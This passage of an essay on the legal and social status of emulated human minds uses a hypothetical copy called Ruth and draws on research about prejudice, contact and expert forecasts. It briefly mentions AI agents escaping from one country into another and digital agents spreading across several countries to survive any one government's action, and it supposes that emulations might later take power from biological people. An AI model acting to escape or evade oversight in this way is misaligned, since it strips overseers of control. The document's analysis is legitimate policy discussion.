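A more stable rule would give each copy the nationality of her original. Ruth was American, so all her copies would be American wherever they ran, and the shared-vote rule would at least have a register to start from. But the government with real power over a copy is the one that can seize her computer. She might vote in Idaho while police in Singapore decided whether to shut her down. A treaty could reduce this problem. Estonia already keeps backups of government data in Luxembourg, under an agreement that gives the servers protections similar to an embassy's. A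 state could seek the same protections for its emulated citizens, though it would have no reason to if it regarded copies as property.

Copies of one person could also have different legal status in different countries. Suppose one of Ruth's copies escapes from Idaho to a server in Norway, which recognises her as a person. Her owner asks Norway to return her as stolen data, while she asks for asylum. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* raises the similar question of whether a country must hand over AI agents that escape into it from another. Bostrom and Shulman add that organisations of like-minded digital agents, spread across several countries, may survive anything one government does to them. A group of Ruth's copies might spread out in this way to protect one another, and a company could spread out its servers to avoid a country's labour laws.

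*Digital minds governance*, a report on expert interviews from early 2026, found that all 25 interviewees who discussed international coordination among experts favoured it. Such coordination is much easier to arrange than an agreement among governments about which country Ruth's copy is a citizen of. Until governments agree, she could be a citizen of one country, property in another and without legal status in the country where she is running.

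## What would entrench or weaken an underclass

Many groups have won rights that the law once refused them, so a bad start for emulated people need not last. For an underclass to persist, something would have to keep renewing the barriers. Bad treatment might do this by making people perform badly, which others then cite to justify the treatment.

### A label that seems to prove itself

Gunnar Myrdal described such a loop in *An American Dilemma* (1944). White prejudice kept Black Americans poor and badly schooled, and white people then took those conditions as grounds for the prejudice. The loop might go like this for Ruth's copy, the emulated bookkeeper.

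1. A disclosure rule puts a mark beside her name, and clients begin to think of marked workers as unreliable.
2. Clients won't pay much for marked workers, so the data centre moves them all to a separate building full of old, cheap machines.
3. The machines are slow and overcrowded. Ruth's copy takes a minute to answer a simple question and misses parts of calls.
4. Clients notice the delay but can't see the machine. They conclude that emulated people are slow-witted and offer even less, so the data centre sends the next arrivals straight to the old building.

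Researchers have tested something like each step on human groups, usually one at a time. The sociologist Devah Pager tested the effect of a label by sending young men to apply for jobs in Milwaukee and having them take turns claiming a criminal record. In results published in 2003, claiming a record cut the callback rate from 34 to 17 per cent for white applicants and from 14 to 5 per cent for Black applicants. For separation, Daniel Aaronson and colleagues studied 1930s maps on which a US federal agency graded neighbourhoods for lending risk. House values and home ownership stayed lower for decades on the worse-graded side of a boundary, though the mapmakers were partly recording differences that already existed.

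The evidence that surroundings affect performance is stronger. In a 1990s American experiment, a lottery gave some poor families vouchers to move to less poor areas. Children who moved before 13 earned about 31 per cent more in their mid-twenties than similar children whose families got no voucher. Dylan Glover and colleagues found that cashiers from ethnic minorities in French supermarkets scanned more slowly and missed more work on days when they were scheduled to work under a prejudiced manager.

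The last step depends on observers overlooking circumstances. In a 1977 experiment at Stanford, students drew roles at random as questioners or contestants in a quiz, and the questioners wrote hard questions on subjects they knew. Observers knew this but still rated the questioners as more knowledgeable than the contestants. Clients who never see the data centre would have even less reason to allow for the circumstances of the emulated people working there.

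The economist Gary Becker argued that employers who discriminate lose out to competitors, which is a good objection to the second step. If Ruth's copy does better work on a good machine, a rival owner could rent one and take the business. But the economists Stephen Coate and Glenn Loury showed in 1993 that low expectations can be self-fulfilling even when everyone is rational. Suppose a good machine costs $2 an hour and an old one costs 60 cents. A client who expects good work pays $2.50 and leaves if the work is poor, so an owner who hopes to keep him for a year pays for the good machine. A client who expects poor work offers only $1 and never checks. The owner can make money at that price only with the old machine, so the client gets the poor work he expected.

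Emulated people would have one advantage over the human groups in these studies. Ruth's copy would recover her speed as soon as somebody moved her to a good machine, whereas a child who grew up in a bad neighbourhood can't get the lost years back. Her supporters could run the same copy on both machines and let clients compare. This would make the loop easy to expose, if whoever controls the hardware allows the test.

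### Fear and moral concern

Fear might also lead people to keep emulated people down. In the 2023 AIMS supplement, Pauketat and colleagues found that people who saw AI as a threat, expected it to endanger humanity or wanted to ban new kinds of AI tended to see less mind in language models and to care less about how people treat AIs. They report that more caution went with less moral concern in every wave of the survey.

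Fear may reduce concern, but people who see no mind in a machine may also find it more alien and so more frightening. Other factors may also influence both attitudes, since age, gender, religion, politics and exposure to AI each predicted most of the attitudes the researchers measured. The caution score is also ambiguous because it averages support for bans on sentient AI, AI-enhanced humans and robot-human hybrids, and somebody could support a ban on sentient AI to spare AIs from suffering.

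Moral concern and perceived threat don't simply trade off over time. Both rose between 2021 and 2023, according to *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper on the main survey. More frightened individuals may care less than their neighbours even as the whole population becomes more frightened and more concerned.

*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* reports four experiments with 2,702 participants, who read about an AI that was autonomous, sentient, both or neither. Describing the AI as sentient raised moral concern more than describing it as autonomous did, but autonomy had the larger effect on perceived threat, so fear and concern seem to have partly different causes. Participants also saw a sentient AI as more autonomous, so campaigners who stress that Ruth's copy can suffer might also make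 her seem harder to control. In a 2017 experiment by Jakub Złotowski and colleagues, people who watched videos of robots that seemed to act on their own felt more threatened and disliked robots more than people who watched remote-controlled ones. Neither project isolated the effect of fear on moral concern, which would require frightening some participants without changing what they believed about the AI's mind.

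All of this research concerns AI in general. People might fear an emulated person less than other AI because she was once someone's neighbour, or more because she could copy herself and compete for their jobs.

Reducing fear would not necessarily produce equality, because someone can want emulated people to be treated well and still want them to obey. In the AIMS supplement, the belief that AIs should be subservient to humans was not clearly linked to either cluster.

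### What experts expect from the public

In early 2025, Lucius Caviola and Bradford Saad asked 67 people for forecasts for *Futures with Digital Minds*. The participants included 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research or policy, 7 professional forecasters and 20 philosophers and other academics. For the questions below, they had to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system built by 2040 and describe the situation ten years later. About 50 of them answered the questions about the public.

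| Forecast | Median |
|---|---|
| Citizens who would give digital minds basic protection from harm | 50% |
| Citizens who would also give them civil rights, such as self-ownership | 30% |
| Chance that at least 10,000 digital minds persistently claim civil rights | 70% |
| Chance that their rights are among the five most contentious issues in US politics | 37.5% |

Only a tenth of those who answered expected a majority to support civil rights. If the medians are right, many citizens would support giving digital minds the kind of legal protection dogs have, while still letting people own them. But the experts disagreed widely about politics, with the middle half of their answers spanning almost 59 percentage points. Most participants had some connection to communities that take digital minds seriously, such as AI safety and effective altruism (a movement that looks for the most effective ways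 of doing good), so they may overestimate how much attention the subject will get.

None of the forecasts in the table is about emulated people. The experts gave a median chance of 88 per cent that brain simulations could in principle have experiences, and 70 per cent that machine-learning systems could. But they gave brain simulations only a 15 per cent chance of being the first digital minds, so the public would probably form opinions about other machines before meeting an emulated person.

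The same report describes a 2025 study by Ali Ladak and Caviola that did ask the public about emulations. Participants imagined that all relevant experts were certain that some very human-like systems, including whole brain emulations, had subjective experience. Most still doubted that these systems would have much of it. If people reacted the same way to a real emulation, agreement among scientists that Ruth's copy feels pain would not be enough to change how clients see her.

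Caviola, a social scientist at the University of Cambridge, predicts a long and bitter dispute over AI rights. In *AI rights will divide us*, he argues that money, fear and favouritism towards one's own group will turn many people against such rights, while attachment to AI companions will lead others to demand them. He expects people to care most about the AIs they talk to and to overlook those that work in the background, much as they love pets and ignore animals in factory farms. *What will society think about AI consciousness?* (Caviola, Sebo and Birch, 2025) also uses attitudes to animals to anticipate attitudes to AI. The comparison suggests that, among emulated people, the copy of Tomas who talks to his widow every evening would have defenders, while a thousand copies of him who check land surveys overnight might have none.

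Caviola's 2026 revision, *AI Consciousness Will Divide Society*, attributes the division partly to AIs seeming human while working differently inside. That cause would be weaker for an emulated person, whose program reproduces a human brain. The conflict of interests he also describes would be at least as strong, because an emulated person could do a human's job. Caviola's *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* argues that legislatures should keep their options open. *Artificial Minds, Human Disagreement* (2026), a Google DeepMind paper, suggests that through continuing public deliberation, people who disagree about consciousness might still find rules they can all accept. Emulated people would benefit less from that deliberation if they couldn't take part.

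### Contact between the groups

The psychologist Gordon Allport proposed in *The Nature of Prejudice* (1954) that contact between groups reduces prejudice, especially when people have equal status, work together towards shared goals and have the authorities' support. In 2006, Thomas Pettigrew and Linda Tropp combined 515 studies of contact and prejudice, covering more than 250,000 people. More contact was associated with less prejudice in 94 per cent of the samples. The average correlation was about −0.21, so contact accounted for less than 5 per cent of the variation in prejudice. Contact helped even without Allport's conditions, though it helped more with them.

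Many of those studies could not rule out that tolerant people seek more contact. In 2019 Elizabeth Levy Paluck, Seth Green and Donald Green reviewed the 27 experiments they could find that assigned contact at random and measured its effects at least a day later. On average, contact still reduced prejudice, but the effect was weaker for racial and ethnic prejudice. No experiment had tested the effect on racial or ethnic prejudice in adults over 25, the age group that includes most of the employers and legislators whom emulated people would need to persuade.

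Liking a colleague may also do little for the rest of her group. Salma Mousa added Muslim players to some teams in a football league for Iraqi Christians displaced by the Islamic State. Christians on mixed teams became more willing to train with Muslims and to vote for a Muslim from another team to win an award. But they were not much more willing to eat at a restaurant in mostly Muslim Mosul. The manager of the shipping firm might likewise defend Ruth's copy and still vote against rights for emulated people.

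The type of contact matters too. Matt Lowe assigned men from different castes in India to cricket teams. Playing on the same team led to more friendships between castes, while playing against men from other castes tended to reduce them. A biological bookkeeper who meets emulated people only as rivals for her job has contact more like that between opponents.

Emulated people could have little useful contact with biological people. If they live in separate data centres and appear only as lines of text, few biological people will get to know them. If they pass as biological, the people they meet will learn nothing about emulated people, and De Freitas and colleagues' shop experiment suggests that discovering they are emulated could make matters worse. Two colleagues who run at very different speeds also can't hold an ordinary conversation unless one of them changes speed.

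Friendly contact can even weaken pressure for change. In an experiment by Tamar Saguy and colleagues, one group had the power to divide course credits between itself and another group. After the groups talked about what they had in common, the less powerful group expected a fair share, but the powerful group was no more generous than after a conversation about their differences. An emulated worker with a kind manager might likewise stop questioning whether anyone should own her.

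### Relatives, speeches and strikes

Relatives could be better allies than colleagues because they already love someone in the group. The American senator Rob Portman voted against federal recognition of same-sex marriage, but in 2013 he announced that he supported same-sex marriage because his son was gay. Families of every class and party have gay children, which spreads sympathy widely. Emulated people would have relatives in every class only if ordinary families could afford a scan, or if companies scanned poor people for their labour.

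Some relatives would reject the copy, and even devoted ones might accept an exemption that protected copies of family members but left copies made for work as property. Ruth's copy could also outlive everyone who knew Ruth, and her descendants in the twenty-third century may feel no closer to the copy than people now feel to an ancestor they know only from a parish register.

Emulated people could also speak for themselves. In 2015, canvassers in Miami talked with voters for about ten minutes about prejudice against transgender people. David Broockman and Joshua Kalla found that these conversations reduced prejudice for at least three months, whether or not the canvasser was transgender. An emulated person or her daughter could hold such a conversation by telephone.

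Emulated people who spoke up for themselves would first have to convince listeners that they had experiences at all. The median expert in the Caviola and Saad survey expected 14 per cent of socially interactive AI systems to claim experiences falsely and persistently. At that rate, a country with 10 million such systems, all without experience, would have 1.4 million false claimants. If it also had 50,000 emulated people who truthfully claimed experiences, about 97 per cent of the claims would be false. A sensible listener who couldn't tell the true claims from the false ones would dismiss nearly all of them. Owners could also stop emulated workers from making public statements, and those who spoke well may be doubted for that reason. Some audiences in the 1840s doubted that Frederick Douglass had ever been a slave because he spoke so well, and he published his autobiography partly to prove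 that he had been.

*Lucius Caviola*, PRISM's account of his research, describes people who refused to harm an AI in economic games even though they thought it was not conscious. Such reluctance might protect emulated people from casual cruelty, but it falls far short of willingness to give them the vote.

Employers could be allies of emulated people, because they would have good reason to oppose a ban on emulated labour. Workers can sometimes use an employer's need for their labour to win rights. In 1941, while the United States was building up its arms industry, the union leader A. Philip Randolph threatened to bring tens of thousands of Black Americans to march on Washington. President Roosevelt responded by banning racial discrimination in defence jobs, and Randolph called off the march.

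Randolph's threat worked because the government could not easily replace the workers or silence the marchers. An employer who needs the skills of Ruth's copy may not need that particular copy, and can start another from a file saved before she became discontented. Emulated workers would have more bargaining power if the law required a copy's consent before anyone copied or restored her. Without such a law, employers would probably defend emulated people's right to work much more readily than their right to leave.

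### If biological people fall behind

The same loop could work against biological people if emulated people became faster and more numerous, and gained enough power to make the rules. Mogensen, Saad and Butlin cite Shulman and Bostrom's suggestion that a digital mind could fit many lifetimes of experience into a few hours. To live eighty years in eight hours, an emulated person would have to run almost 90,000 times faster than a biological one.

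Even at the much lower speed that Hanson expects in offices, emulated managers would soon stop inviting biological people to meetings. Those people would learn of decisions only after the managers had done subjective months of further work, so their advice would be out of date. The managers would then conclude that biological minds are unsuited to responsibility. Better hardware can't make a living brain run faster, so a biological person could escape this judgment only by uploading.

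This exclusion would probably mean neglect more often than forced labour, since biological workers would be too slow to be worth owning. Biological people would still need food, land and clean air, which a society of software might not bother to protect. Income from property might support them, but *AI rights will divide us* points out that this income depends on laws passed by human voters. If copies could vote, humans might soon be a minority of voters.

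The conditions for each outcome are inferences from the economic, legal and historical evidence.

| Outcome | Conditions that would favour it |
|---|---|
| Emulated people form the underclass | Other people own their hardware and may copy them freely, they have no legal standing, and biological voters or owners control the law |
| Biological people form the underclass | Emulated people own their hardware and control the law, they run much faster, and most biological people own little |
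| Poor people of both kinds are at the bottom | Both groups have equal rights, but a decent life depends on owning assets |
| There is no lasting underclass | Both groups have legal standing and a secure income, emulated people have guaranteed computing time, and the law limits copying |

If AI that was never human does most of the work, neither emulated nor biological people would have much bargaining power as workers, and owning the AI would matter more than speed. One outcome could also lead to another. The first emulated people might be few and owned by companies, but they might later become numerous enough to take power from the biological people who had excluded them.

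Societies have handled such transfers of power differently. South Africa's 1996 constitution, written after the first election in which the Black majority could vote, protects property owners but allows the state to take land for reform if it pays compensation. Zimbabwe's 1979 independence settlement also protected owners, but only for ten years, and from 2000 the government seized most white-owned commercial farms. If biological people gave up control in return for legal guarantees, those guarantees would need to last much longer, because the emulated people they had once owned might still be alive and voting centuries later.
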